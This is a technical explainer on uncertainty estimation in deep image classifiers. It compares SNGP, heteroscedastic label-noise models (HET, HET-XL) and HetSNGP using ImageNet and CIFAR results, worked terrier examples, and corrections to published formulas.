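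The choice of score can matter more than the choice of network. Liu and colleagues also tried the relative Mahalanobis distance, which is the distance from an image's features to the average features of the nearest class, minus their distance to the average features of all training images. With this score, the plain network detects CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.809, against 0.804 for SNGP. With the Dempster–Shafer score, which uses the overall size of the logits, SNGP does worse than the plain network on CIFAR-10 (0.784 against 0.804) but better on house numbers (0.894 against 0.841). These results give no reason to adopt SNGP for detecting images that closely resemble the training data.

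On ImageNet, with ResNet-50, the gains are smaller but follow the same pattern:

| Network | Accuracy, clean / ImageNet-C | ECE, clean / ImageNet-C | NLL, ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.2% / 40.5% | 0.032 / 0.103 | 3.21 |
| Gaussian process layer only | 76.0% / 41.3% | 0.017 / 0.049 | 3.06 |
| SNGP | 76.1% / 41.1% | 0.013 / 0.045 | 3.03 |

SNGP halves the calibration error on corrupted photographs at almost no cost in accuracy on clean ones. The test included no OOD detection.

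### How much does spectral normalisation add?

SNGP uses spectral normalisation mainly to prevent feature collapse, but in both tables the Gaussian process layer alone gives nearly all of the improvement. On corrupted CIFAR-100 images, adding spectral normalisation as well changes the ECE from 0.059 to 0.060. On house numbers it raises the AUROC from 0.835 to 0.846, which is well within the variation between seeds. On CIFAR-10 it lowers the AUROC from 0.964 to 0.960.

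This may mean that collapse hardly matters for these images, or that a bound of 6 is too loose to prevent it. The toy experiment and a test on language slightly support the second explanation. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to sort users' requests to a chatbot into 150 kinds and to detect requests of any other kind. There they could set the bound to 0.95, although they normalised only one dense layer near the output. Adding spectral normalisation to the Gaussian process layer raised the AUROC from 0.941 to 0.969 and lowered the ECE from 0.075 to 0.014. But spectral normalisation also helped at a bound of 10 on a task with bacterial DNA, so the size of the bound cannot be the whole explanation.

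Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort and colleagues published in 2020, is a stricter remedy. It penalises the network during training whenever its output reacts too strongly or too weakly to a change in its input. Liu and colleagues tested this penalty with their own output layer, since DUQ's original one is hard to train with many classes. On CIFAR-100 the combination was slightly less accurate than SNGP, at 79.7% against 80.3%, and its ECE on corrupted images was 0.269, no better than the plain network's. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty restricts the network too much on harder tasks, and add that it can make training deep residual networks unstable.

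The results for the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, which omits the subtraction, are a bigger problem for the theory. This score is based directly on distances between features, so it should work well if SNGP's features preserve a meaningful distance. But its AUROC for CIFAR-10 images is 0.576 with SNGP's features and 0.780 with the plain network's. For house numbers it is 0.533, close to guessing, against 0.764. Liu and colleagues suspect that networks with a Gaussian process layer retain features of the background that distort this score. Their explanation is consistent with the results for the relative version, which corrects for what all training images have in common and raises SNGP's AUROC on CIFAR-10 images to 0.804. On house numbers, though, SNGP's AUROC rises only to 0.712, still below the plain network's 0.755.

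### Which distance is meaningful?

Spectral normalisation limits how much a network distorts distances between images, but these distances are measured in pixel values and often have little to do with what the images show. A CIFAR-sized photograph of a terrier has 3,072 pixel values, here scaled between 0 and 1. Darkening every value by 0.1 moves the image a Euclidean distance of 5.5 without changing the dog. Redrawing the ears in a patch of 6 by 6 pixels, by changing each of its 108 values by 0.5, moves the image only 5.2 but may turn a Norwich terrier into a Norfolk terrier.

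In 2020, Liu and colleagues expected the two-sided bound to preserve a semantically meaningful distance rather than the distance between pixels. In the more cautious journal version, they prove that a bound on pixel distance also implies some bound on the meaningful distance, provided the ratio between the two distances is finite. But the constants in that bound depend on the pair of images, and the bound loosens as the ratio becomes more extreme. For the terrier's ears, the theorem guarantees only that the network does not map the two versions to exactly the same features.

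They also argue, more practically, that limiting how much a network stretches and flattens the feature space should preserve some information that the labels did not require, whatever distance one considers meaningful. Ordinary training stretches the space along the few directions that separate the classes and flattens the others. In their view, data augmentation and pretraining on large collections preserve this information better where they are available, because they teach the network which changes matter. Spectral normalisation works without knowing which changes matter and applies to every input, but it treats all directions of change alike.

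An image's distance from the decision boundary is also useful. Liu and colleagues recommend it for finding ambiguous images when the test images come from the training distribution. They recommend distance from the training data when a shift is likely and a confident mistake would be dangerous. SNGP's probabilities combine both, since the logits reflect distance from the decision boundary and the variance reflects distance from the training data.

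### Calibration under shift

Postels and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, compared methods that, like SNGP, estimate model uncertainty with a single deterministic network. These methods detected OOD inputs well and scaled to realistic vision tasks, but were poorly calibrated under distribution shift. Liu and colleagues, however, found that SNGP was much better calibrated than the plain network on the corrupted CIFAR and ImageNet images.

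Part of the disagreement may be due to the baseline. Liu and colleagues fitted SNGP's kernel amplitude on held-out images, and they say it acts much like a temperature. None of the networks they compared has ordinary temperature scaling, which would have added one parameter to the plain network. Some of the fall in ECE from 0.258 to 0.060 could therefore come from lower confidence on all images, regardless of their distance from the training data. The better detection of house numbers is harder to explain this way, because they found that the amplitude has little effect on OOD detection.

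In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg rate the evidence from earlier publications and treat deep ensembles as the gold standard for uncertainty quality. They also rate three single-pass methods that need less compute as top-tier for OOD detection: DUQ; its successor DUE, which puts a different kind of Gaussian process on the features; and DDU, which estimates how densely the training data fill the region around an image's features. In Liu and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiments, however, the DUQ penalty with a Gaussian process layer detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.777, below the plain network's 0.799. This result fits poorly with the survey's rating of DUQ, but the combination lacks DUQ's own output layer, so it does not test the original method. A plain network with a temperature fitted on the same held-out images would be a more informative baseline for SNGP and would show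 how much of the calibration gain depends on distance.

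## How can a network learn which images have doubtful labels?

If a photograph of a terrier with its ears hidden in a hedge closely resembles many training photographs, SNGP gives it a low variance, even though annotators disagree about the breed. A heteroscedastic classifier models this doubt about the label by adding random noise to the logits and learning from the training labels how much noise each image needs. The noise is called heteroscedastic because its size varies with the input, whereas homoscedastic noise has a constant size.

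Kendall and Gal proposed a classifier of this kind in 2017. *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2020) connected it to a model that economists use for choices between products. *Correlated Input-Dependent Label Noise in Large-Scale Image Classification* (Collier, Mustafa and colleagues, 2021) allowed the noise to be correlated between classes. HetSNGP uses this version to model data uncertainty.

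### The label as the highest of several noisy scores

In the economists' model, every class $c$ has a utility, which is the sum of a fixed part and a random part:

$$u_c(x) = \mu_c(x) + \varepsilon_c$$

The label is the class with the highest utility. For the terrier, $\mu_c$ describes how well the photograph fits breed $c$, and $\varepsilon_c$ represents whatever influences a particular annotator on a particular day. The probability of a label is therefore the probability that its class has the highest utility.

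The ordinary softmax is a special case of this model. Suppose the random parts are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve for which $P(\varepsilon \le t) = \exp(-e^{-t})$. To find $p_c$, one takes the density of $u_c$ at some value $t$, multiplies it by the probability that all other utilities are below $t$, and integrates over $t$:

$$p_c = \int e^{-(t-\mu_c)} \exp\Bigl(-\sum_{j} e^{-(t-\mu_j)}\Bigr)\,dt = \frac{e^{\mu_c}}{\sum_j e^{\mu_j}}$$

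The substitution $z = e^{-t}$ reduces the integral to $e^{\mu_c}\int_0^\infty e^{-zS}\,dz = e^{\mu_c}/S$, where $S$ is the sum of all the $e^{\mu_j}$. An ordinary classifier thus already assumes random noise in the labels, independent between classes and with a standard deviation of about 1.28 for every class and image.

Collier and colleagues consider both assumptions too restrictive. A photograph can leave much doubt about a dog's breed but none about whether the animal is an elephant, so the noise should differ between classes. It should also be correlated between classes, because doubt about one breed usually comes with doubt about similar breeds. They replace the Gumbel noise with Gaussian noise, $\varepsilon(x) \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \Sigma(x))$, and the network computes the covariance matrix $\Sigma(x)$ from the image. The diagonal holds the variance of each class's noise, and the other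 entries describe how the noise of two classes varies together. The 2020 version of the method used only the diagonal.

### Random draws and the softmax temperature

With Gaussian noise, the integral no longer has a closed form. The program estimates it by the Monte Carlo method: it draws many noise vectors, adds each to the mean logits and averages the results. Simply counting how often each class comes out highest would make training impossible, because a tiny change in the weights almost never changes the winner of a draw, and the gradient is then zero. The program therefore applies a softmax with a temperature $\tau$ to each of the $S$ draws:

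$$p_c \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \text{softmax}\left(\frac{\mu(x) + \varepsilon^{(s)}(x)}{\tau}\right)_c$$

With two utilities of 3 and 2, the higher one gets a probability of 0.73 at $\tau = 1$ and 0.99995 at $\tau = 0.1$. A low temperature closely approximates the assumed process, in which the highest utility is always chosen, so the bias is small. But most draws then contribute almost nothing to the gradient and the few near-ties contribute a great deal, so the gradient is erratic. A high temperature has the opposite effect. Collier and colleagues measured lower bias and higher gradient variance at low temperatures throughout training on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with 12.8 million images and 21,843 classes.

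The best temperature has to be found by trying different values on held-out images. It was 0.15 on ImageNet-21k and 0.9 on ImageNet, but 3 and 10 on two small datasets with artificially corrupted labels. At a temperature of 10, utilities of 3 and 2 give probabilities of 0.52 and 0.48. Neither class clearly wins, so faithfulness to the economists' model can hardly explain why that temperature works best.

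In the 2021 model, the last layer computes both the means and the scale of the noise as weighted sums of the features, so the network could cancel any temperature by multiplying both by $\tau$. The temperature therefore affects training, including the scale at which the logits start and how strongly a penalty on large weights restrains them, but not which predictions the network can express. The temperature scaling described in the previous section is instead applied after training and cannot change the predicted class.

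Temperature still has a large effect. On ImageNet-21k, the 2020 model with a temperature of 1, which is Kendall and Gal's version, had an average accuracy of 45.9%, the same as the plain network. With the best temperature it reached 46.8%. Tuning the temperature of the plain network raised its accuracy to 46.3%, so almost half of the improvement did not require learned noise.

### A covariance matrix that fits in memory

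A full covariance matrix for 21,843 classes has about 239 million distinct entries for every image, far too many for a network to compute. Collier and colleagues build the matrix from a few shared sources of noise instead:

$$\Sigma(x) = V(x)V(x)^\top + \text{diag}\bigl(d(x)^2\bigr)$$

Here $V(x)$ has one row per class and only $R$ columns, and $d(x)$ gives each class its own noise. To draw a sample, the program multiplies $V(x)$ by $R$ random numbers and adds this separate noise. One of the $R$ numbers might shift probability between the two terriers when their ears are hidden.

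For ImageNet, $V(x)$ has 15 columns. Together with the diagonal, these add 16 outputs per class to the last layer. Each output has 2,048 weights and a bias, so a ResNet-152 (a residual network of 152 layers) grows from 60 to 93 million parameters. On ImageNet-21k, with 50 columns, computing $V(x)$ alone would take $2{,}048 \times 21{,}843 \times 50$ weights, or over 2.2 billion.

A smaller version learns one fixed matrix $V$ for all images, so that only a scale factor for each class depends on the image. This reduces the 2.2 billion parameters to 44.8 million, plus about 1.1 million for the fixed matrix. However, in the shared part of the noise, the strength of the correlation between two classes is the same for every image, and only the amount of noise can vary. The network can therefore represent that a photograph leaves the breed in doubt, but it can't represent that two breeds are hard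 to tell apart from behind and easy to tell apart from the front.

### Why a doubtful label loses influence

A classifier might give three classes, Norwich terrier, Norfolk terrier and elephant, mean logits of 3, 1 and 0. Without noise, the softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. For simplicity, this example uses two equally likely noise draws instead of thousands of Gaussian ones. The first adds 2 to the Norwich logit and subtracts 2 from the Norfolk logit, and the second does the reverse. The logits are then either 5, −1 and 0 or 1, 3 and 0, and averaging the softmax probabilities over the two draws gives 0.55, 0.42 and 0.02.

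The table compares this with other noise of the same size. The variance of each breed's logit is 4 in all rows but the first.

| Noise in the two breeds' logits | Norwich | Norfolk | Elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Opposite directions (covariance −4) | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Independent (covariance 0) | 0.66 | 0.26 | 0.07 |
| Same direction (covariance +4) | 0.77 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

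The doubt stays between the two breeds only if the noise raises one terrier's score when it lowers the other's. With independent noise, both terriers sometimes get low scores at once, which makes the label "elephant" more likely too.

Now suppose that an annotator has labelled the photograph "Norfolk". The loss (the negative log-likelihood) is 2.17 without noise and 0.86 with opposite noise. The label also has less influence on the mean logits. *Logistic-Normal Likelihoods for Heteroscedastic Label Noise* (Englesson, Mehrpanah and Azizpour, 2023) derives the gradient for this type of classifier, which is an average over the draws, weighted towards those that already give the label a high probability. Here, the size of the gradient on the mean Norfolk logit falls from 0.89 to 0.16. The noise accounts for the surprising label, so the label does less to change what the network has learned about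 how Norfolk terriers look.

If the label is "Norwich", the same noise raises the loss from 0.17 to 0.59. Here the noise lowers the average loss only if fewer than about 76% of such photographs carry the label "Norwich". A network that added noise everywhere would have a higher loss on all its clearly labelled images, so training needs no extra rule to limit the noise.

Collier and colleagues use a Taylor expansion to derive the same tendency when the noise is small. If $s_j$ and $s_k$ are the noise-free probabilities of a rival class and the labelled class, raising the noise covariance between the two classes changes the log-likelihood in proportion to $-s_j(1-2s_k)$. Training therefore pushes this covariance below zero when the rival is likely and the labelled class is not. If two rival classes are both likely, training pushes the covariance between them above zero.

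### Results on ImageNet and WebVision

Collier and colleagues trained a ResNet-152 on ImageNet with five random seeds for each model. They used 10,000 draws per image, which takes less computation than you might expect because only the last layer is repeated for each draw.

| Network | Accuracy, 90 epochs | Accuracy, 270 epochs | NLL, 90 epochs | NLL, 270 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 76.5% | 76.7% | 0.98 | 1.08 |
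| Diagonal covariance | 78.3% | 78.7% | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Full (low-rank) covariance | 78.5% | 79.3% | 0.86 | 0.92 |

At 270 epochs, or passes through the training data, the accuracy rises by 2.6 points. The diagonal alone provides 2.0 of these, and correlations between classes, which were new in the 2021 model, add the other 0.6. Collier and colleagues conclude that the new models overfit less to noisy labels, because their accuracy gains more from the longer training. However, the negative log-likelihood gets worse with longer training for all three networks, which is evidence against part of this claim. It increases by 0.06 for the full covariance and 0.10 for the plain network, so the noise reduces the overfitting but doesn't stop it.

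WebVision has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, but the labels for its 2.4 million training images come automatically from nearby text on the web. A different network, InceptionResNet-v2, reached 76.6% accuracy on WebVision with the full covariance, a record at the time. The plain network got 76.1%, which already beat the previous best of 75.0%, probably because it was trained for longer. On ImageNet's validation photographs, the same networks scored 67.0% without the full covariance and 68.6% with it.

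If the method works by modelling label noise, it should help more on WebVision than on ImageNet, whose labels people checked. Its gain on WebVision's own validation images is only 0.5 points. The comparison is rough because the architecture and training schedule differ, and Collier and colleagues reused the ImageNet temperature without retuning it.

### HET-XL: noise in the features

The number of additional parameters still grows with the number of classes. Collier, Jenatton and colleagues (2023), in *Massively Scaling Heteroscedastic Classifiers*, removed this dependence by adding the noise one step earlier, to the features instead of the logits. They call the earlier method HET and the new one HET-XL. If $W$ is the matrix that turns the features $h(x)$ into logits, the two compute

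$$\text{HET: } \; W^\top h(x) + \varepsilon(x) \qquad\qquad \text{HET-XL: } \; W^\top\bigl(h(x) + \varepsilon'(x)\bigr)$$

The noise $\varepsilon'$ has as many dimensions as the features (2,048 for a ResNet-152), regardless of the number of classes. It is still Gaussian after multiplication by $W$, and its covariance in the logits is $W^\top \Sigma'(x) W$. For instance, noise in a feature that describes the ears would move the logits of the two terriers in opposite directions and barely change the elephant's. On ImageNet-21k, HET increases the size of the network by 88% and HET-XL by 8%.

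HET-XL also learns the temperature as a parameter during training. This would be risky on a small dataset, because the network could lower its training loss by becoming overconfident. But on very large datasets the network sees each image only a few times, so the training loss is a reasonable guide to the loss on new images. In a smaller trial on ImageNet-21k, the learned temperature gave 43.5% accuracy, compared with 43.3% for a search over eight fixed values and 42.8% for a more elaborate search that took 30 training runs.

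The table shows how often the top predicted class was correct for ResNet-152 networks. JFT-300M and JFT-4B are Google's internal collections of about 300 million and 4 billion images.

| Network | JFT-300M | ImageNet-21k | JFT-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 42.9% | 46.1% | 50.8% |
| Plain, learned temperature | 44.9% | 45.8% | 51.4% |
| HET, tuned temperature | 44.4% | 47.5% | 51.2% |
| HET, learned temperature | 46.1% | 47.5% | not reported |
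| HET-XL, temperature not learned | 46.0% | 47.5% | 51.3% |
| HET-XL | 46.7% | 48.6% | 51.7% |

HET-XL is the best network in every column. On the two JFT collections, a plain network with a learned temperature does better than HET and achieves more than half of HET-XL's gain. The temperature doesn't let a plain classifier express anything new, so it must help by making training easier. On ImageNet-21k, where the networks trained for 90 epochs, the temperature does not help the plain network, and HET-XL gains 2.5 points. With a vision transformer instead, HET-XL's gain on ImageNet-21k shrinks to 0.2 points.

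Computing time depends on the number of draws. With 1,000 draws, HET-XL took 3,278 hours of processor time on ImageNet-21k and HET took 1,786, because HET-XL multiplies every draw by $W$. With a single draw, HET-XL took 1,171 hours and was more accurate than HET with 1,000 draws, at 47.6% against 47.5%.

### Does the covariance show which labels are doubtful?

Collier and colleagues averaged the covariance matrices over ImageNet's 50,000 validation images and listed the ten class pairs with the largest absolute covariances. These include classes that look alike or often appear together: partridge and ruffed grouse (−0.46), two nearly identical classes for missiles (−0.44), screen and monitor (−0.37), Welsh springer spaniel and Blenheim spaniel (0.28), French bulldog and Boston terrier (0.27), and tennis ball and racket (−0.26). There are almost half a million possible pairs, so such pairs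 are very unlikely to top the list by chance.

The signs of the covariances are harder to interpret. According to the Taylor expansion, classes that annotators mistake for each other should have negative covariance, and classes that appear together in photographs should have positive covariance. But the spaniels and the bulldog pair have positive values, and the tennis ball and racket have a negative one. One reason may be that the predictions do not determine the sign. Adding the same random number to all logits leaves every softmax probability unchanged, but it adds that number's variance to every entry of the covariance matrix. A covariance of −0.2 can become +0.3 without changing the predictions. The list is good evidence that the noise follows similarity between classes, but weaker evidence about how annotators confuse them.

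The problem goes beyond the sign, because the labels constrain only the predicted probabilities, and different means and covariances can produce the same probabilities. With two classes and a temperature near zero, the probability of the first class depends only on $m/s$, where $m$ is the difference between the means and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference in noise. The probability is 84% when $m$ and $s$ are both 1, and also when they are both 2. Even a thousand labels for the same photograph could not distinguish these cases, and a plain softmax can give 84% with no learned noise. Any information about the covariance has to come from the restrictions on the network, which must compute the means and the noise for all images from the same features.

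With a single label per image, noise is also hard to distinguish from error. Englesson and colleagues show this for a related model. They turn each label into a target $y$ in the space of logits, after smoothing it slightly so that the target is finite, and treat the classification as a regression with Gaussian noise. For one image, the covariance that fits best is

$$\Sigma^{\text{opt}} = (y - \mu)(y - \mu)^\top$$

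This is the network's error written as a matrix. If the label is right and the prediction is poor, the model still records the difference as label noise, an acknowledged limitation. The estimate can improve only because a network tends to assign similar noise to similar images, so one wrong prediction matters less when hundreds of similar terrier images have consistent labels.

### Label noise or better training?

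Experiments with artificial noise give the best support for the label-noise explanation. Collier and colleagues redrew some of the CIFAR-10 training labels at random, then measured accuracy on correct labels. The table gives averages over 25 runs for the diagonal model with its best temperature. The share of redrawn labels differed between classes in every row except "uniform".

| Average share of labels redrawn | Plain | Learned noise | Gain |
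|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88.7% | 89.2% | 0.5 |
| 10.5% | 86.4% | 87.1% | 0.7 |
| 20% (uniform) | 83.8% | 84.9% | 1.1 |
| 21% | 84.3% | 85.9% | 1.6 |
| 42.5% | 76.6% | 80.7% | 4.1 |

The gain grows with the amount of noise, as expected if the model discounts wrong labels. But the two middle rows, which have almost equal shares of redrawn labels, show that most of the gain does not require noise that varies with the image. With uniform noise, every image is equally likely to have its label redrawn, so the model cannot learn which images are doubtful, but it still gains 1.1 points.

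On ImageNet itself, several simpler changes produce much of the improvement. Collier and colleagues report all of these results for a ResNet-152 trained for 270 epochs:

| Network | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain | 76.7% |
| Plain, with as many parameters as the full model | 77.1% |
| Plain, with sigmoid outputs | 78.2% |
| Diagonal covariance, Taylor approximation without random draws | 78.2% |
| Full covariance, one draw | 78.5% |
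| Full covariance, 10,000 draws | 79.3% |

The second row shows that the noise model's larger size does not explain its advantage. Collier and colleagues added a layer of 11,500 units to the plain network, bringing it to 93 million parameters, and it gained only 0.4 points. This test does not rule out that the advantage comes from regularisation, meaning anything that makes a network generalise better by limiting how closely it fits the training data.

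The result with one draw is more troubling, because the model keeps 1.8 points of its 2.6-point gain on ImageNet. The discounting in the terrier example works by averaging the probabilities over the draws before taking the logarithm. With one draw there is nothing to average, and the loss is a convex function of the noisy logits, so noise with a mean of zero can only raise it on average. For the label "Norfolk" in the example, the average loss would be 3.09 with noise and 2.17 without. Training on one draw at a time therefore does not reward the network for using noise to discount a doubtful label, so most of the gain on ImageNet does not depend on this mechanism. The noise may simply act as a regulariser, as other random disturbances during training do.

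The Taylor approximation suggests the opposite, because it keeps a form of the discounting, has no random draws, and recovers 1.5 of the diagonal model's 2.0 points. Sigmoid outputs, which treat each class as a separate yes-or-no question, gain 1.5 points without discounting or random draws. Collier and colleagues argue that the sigmoid helps because the ordinary softmax makes the wrong assumption about noise. They found that adding it to the full covariance model brought almost no further gain (79.35%), which suggests that both changes fix the same problem but does not establish that the problem is label noise. The 0.8-point difference between one draw and 10,000 is a more plausible measure of the discounting's own contribution, though more draws also make the gradient steadier.

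HET-XL's results fit this reading. Collier and colleagues attribute its advantage over HET mainly to the learned temperature and to the regularising effect of fewer parameters. They also tried a version that randomly assigned classes to 2,048 groups and gave every class in a group the same noise. JFT-300M has 18,291 classes, so about nine classes shared each noise value, and two similar breeds in the same group could no longer differ in noise. This version was still more accurate than HET with a tuned temperature, at 45.2% against 44.4%.

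Human annotators' mistakes are a more realistic test than artificial label errors. Englesson and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N, which are the CIFAR training images with new labels from human annotators. CIFAR-10N has three labels per image, and its hardest version uses a wrong label whenever at least one of the three is wrong. On that version, the plain network reached 59.0% accuracy, the full-covariance classifier 63.3%, and label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the given label to all the others, 63.1%. On CIFAR-100N, label smoothing reached 46.0% and the full-covariance classifier 45.6%. Label smoothing treats every image the same, yet on human labels it did about as well as a classifier that should learn which images are doubtful.

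The learned noise has a clearer advantage when label mistakes follow a pattern. When Englesson and colleagues changed 30% of the CIFAR-100 labels to the next class in the list, the full-covariance classifier reached 56.4% accuracy and label smoothing 44.7%. Their own logistic-normal model reached 64.1%, and 74.3% on the hardest human labels. In that model, a label has less influence on the prediction the further the two are apart, so gross mistakes lose most of their effect. The full-covariance classifier lacks this property. When Englesson and colleagues corrupted CIFAR-10 labels at random, it eventually fitted many of the wrong ones, and its accuracy on clean images fell.

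These tests all measure accuracy, which can improve even if the network assigns noise to the wrong images. A more direct test would compare the noise it assigns to each image with how often people disagree about the label. CIFAR-10N has three labels per image, which is enough for a rough version of this test.

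## Why are the two uncertainties complementary, and how can one model hold both?

SNGP and the heteroscedastic classifier both lower a network's confidence by adding variance to its logits, but this variance depends on different things. In SNGP it depends on where the training images lie. For a Gaussian process trained with a squared loss, Liu and colleagues give a formula for the variance of a new image's logit. In its simplest form it is

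$$\text{var}(x) = k(x,x) - k_*^\top (\mathbf{K} + I)^{-1} k_*$$

where $\mathbf{K}$ holds the kernel values between all pairs of training images and $k_*$ those between $x$ and each training image. The labels do not appear in this formula. If someone replaced them all with random ones and kept the features fixed, the variance would stay the same everywhere. In classification the labels have an indirect effect, because the precision matrix weights each training image by $\hat p(1-\hat p)$, but SNGP still has no separate term for disagreement between annotators.

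A heteroscedastic classifier learns its noise from the labels, so it has no training signal in regions without labelled images, and the training loss does not reward extra noise there. It computes the noise for a distant image with the same weights as for any other, so the result may be large or small.

An image can be near the training data or far from it, and its label can be clear or doubtful. The table shows the four combinations for a classifier trained on photographs.

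| Image | SNGP | Heteroscedastic classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a house cat (near, clear) | Works | Works |
| Photograph of a terrier with hidden ears (near, doubtful) | Fails: low variance, as for any familiar image | Works: noise between the two breeds |
| Pencil drawing of a house cat (far, clear) | Works: high variance | Fails: the noise need not grow |
| Pencil drawing of a terrier with hidden ears (far, doubtful) | Spreads the doubt over all classes | Confines the doubt to the two breeds |

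"Fails" in the second row slightly overstates SNGP's weakness. Its mean logits can still learn a 60 to 40 split between the breeds, as an ordinary softmax classifier's can, but SNGP has no way to give doubtful labels less influence during training.

In the fourth case, each method gives only part of the answer. In the earlier terrier example, the mean logits are 3 for Norwich terrier, 1 for Norfolk terrier and 0 for elephant. The label noise adds 2 to either terrier's logit and subtracts 2 from the other's. The model variance of 7.6 halves all the logits.

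| Variance in the logits | Norwich | Norfolk | Elephant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Label noise only | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Model variance only | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| Both | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.11 |

Including only label noise makes the elephant less likely, although a network that has never processed a drawing has little basis for ruling it out. Including only model variance corrects this but leaves the Norwich terrier almost three times as likely as the Norfolk terrier. Including both brings the probabilities of the two breeds closer together, and the elephant remains possible.

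### A Gaussian process with noise on top

HetSNGP combines the two in a model of how a label comes about. Fortuin and colleagues assume three steps:

$$f_c \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \mathbf{K}), \qquad u_i \sim \mathcal{N}\bigl(f_i, \Sigma(x_i)\bigr), \qquad y_i = \arg\max_c\, u_{ic}$$

$f$ is like a table with a row for every image and a column for every class. The Gaussian process fills in each column separately, giving similar images similar values. The second step adds noise to each row. The network computes the noise's covariance matrix from the image, so similar classes can get correlated noise. Each image's label is the class with the highest value in its row.

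Because the noise is independent of $f$, the covariances add. For class $c$ of image $i$ and class $d$ of image $j$,

$$\text{Cov}(u_{ic}, u_{jd}) = k(x_i, x_j)\,[c = d] + \Sigma_{cd}(x_i)\,[i = j]$$

where a bracket equals one if the condition in it holds and zero otherwise. Two nearly identical photographs of the terrier have almost the same $f$, so the label of one is informative about the other. Their noise is independent, as if two annotators had guessed separately. More such photographs therefore reduce the doubt about $f$ but leave the noise as it is, which matches the definitions of model and data uncertainty.

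The formula contains no covariance between different classes of different images, such as that between the Norwich logit of one photograph and the Norfolk logit of another. Fortuin and colleagues mention a full covariance as a possible extension that would need more computation.

### Training and prediction step by step

An exact calculation would be too expensive, so HetSNGP takes over the approximations of the two methods it combines. Random Fourier features $\Phi(x)$ replace the kernel, and a few shared sources of noise replace the full matrix $\Sigma(x)$. The logit of class $c$ becomes

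$$u_c(x) = \Phi(x)^\top \beta_c + d_c(x)\,\varepsilon_c + \bigl(V(x)\,\varepsilon'\bigr)_c$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon'$ are standard normal random numbers. The first term is SNGP's output layer, and the other two are the heteroscedastic noise. All three use the same features $h(x)$ from the hidden layers, so one can add HetSNGP to an existing network as a single output layer.

Training proceeds as follows:

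1. The program draws the random weights of the Fourier features once and keeps them fixed.
2. For each batch of images, it computes the mean logits $\Phi(x)^\top\hat\beta_c$ and the noise scales $d(x)$ and $V(x)$.
3. It draws many sets of noise, adds each to the mean logits, applies a softmax with temperature $\tau$, and averages the probabilities.
4. It adjusts the hidden layers, the noise layer and $\hat\beta$ to reduce the loss, and applies spectral normalisation to the hidden layers.
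5. In the last pass through the data, it adds up the precision matrix of the output weights, as in SNGP.

The output weights have a single value $\hat\beta$ during training, so the model variance doesn't affect the training loss and enters only at prediction. For a new image, the program repeatedly draws output weights from their fitted normal distribution, which give one plausible output layer, together with noise values that represent one possible annotator. It then averages the softmax probabilities from all the draws.

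Fortuin and colleagues also tried drawing the output weights during training. On ImageNet, this left accuracy at 77.2% but slightly worsened the NLL (from 0.922 to 0.939) and the ECE (from 0.036 to 0.053). Their main ImageNet experiment used 15 shared noise sources and a temperature of 1.25, while their CIFAR-100 experiment used six sources and a temperature of 0.5. Both used 5,000 draws.

### Errors in the published formulas

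Two signs in the paper are wrong. One is in the kernel, given as $\exp(\|h - h'\|^2/\lambda)$, which would make similarity grow with distance. The exponent should be negative, as in SNGP's kernel. With $\lambda = 2$ and a distance of 3, the correct kernel gives 0.011 and the published one gives 90, which is impossible for the covariance of two variables that each have a variance of 1. The error does not affect the method, because the program never computes the kernel directly and the random Fourier features approximate the correct version.

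The paper also subtracts the ridge penalty, which should discourage large output weights, from the loss. Training could then lower the loss without limit by making the weights larger. The penalty has to be added, as it is in Liu and colleagues' version:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \log p(y_i \mid x_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat\beta\|^2$$

A less obvious discrepancy is that the training algorithm averages the logarithms of the probabilities over the draws, while Fortuin and colleagues' prediction formula averages the probabilities themselves. Under the published algorithm, as in training on a single draw, noise could only increase the expected loss, so training would not encourage the network to give less weight to doubtful labels. This is probably also a slip in the algorithm, because the paper's description of training elsewhere implies that the probabilities are averaged first.

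### Is a distant image uncertain whatever its label noise?

Fortuin and colleagues argue that the uncertainty far from the training data will be large "regardless of the heteroscedastic variance", because the two variances add up. An example with two classes shows how large it is. Let $m$ be the mean difference between the two logits and $v$ its total variance. The confidence is then approximately

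$$\text{sigmoid}\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \pi v/8}}\right), \qquad \text{sigmoid}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

*Rethinking Approximate Gaussian Inference in Classification* (Mucsányi, Da Costa and Hennig, 2025) sets out the derivation. The sigmoid is close to the cumulative distribution function of a normal distribution, scaled to have the same slope at zero. The average of this scaled function over a normally distributed input has an exact formula, and converting the result back to a sigmoid gives the expression above.

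In HetSNGP, the model variance of a logit has an upper limit of about 1. The vector $\Phi(x)$ has a length of about 1 and each output weight starts with a variance of 1, so the logit's variance is about 1 before training, and training images can only reduce it. The example uses a model variance of 0.05 near the data and 1 far away, and a label variance of 0.1 for a clear label and 4 for a doubtful one. The mean difference is 2 in all four cases, which would give a confidence of 0.88 without any variance.

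| | Clear label | Doubtful label |
|---|---|---|
| Near the training data | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Far from the training data | 0.84 | 0.76 |

Distance lowers the confidence by only three percentage points when the label is clear, and by about one and a half when it is doubtful. The familiar terrier photograph gets a lower confidence than the distant drawing of a cat, so an OOD detector based on confidence would flag the photograph first. The claim is correct only in that label noise cannot cancel the model variance. But a variance of 1 has little effect on confidence, and a familiar image with a doubtful label can have a higher total uncertainty than a distant image with a clear label.

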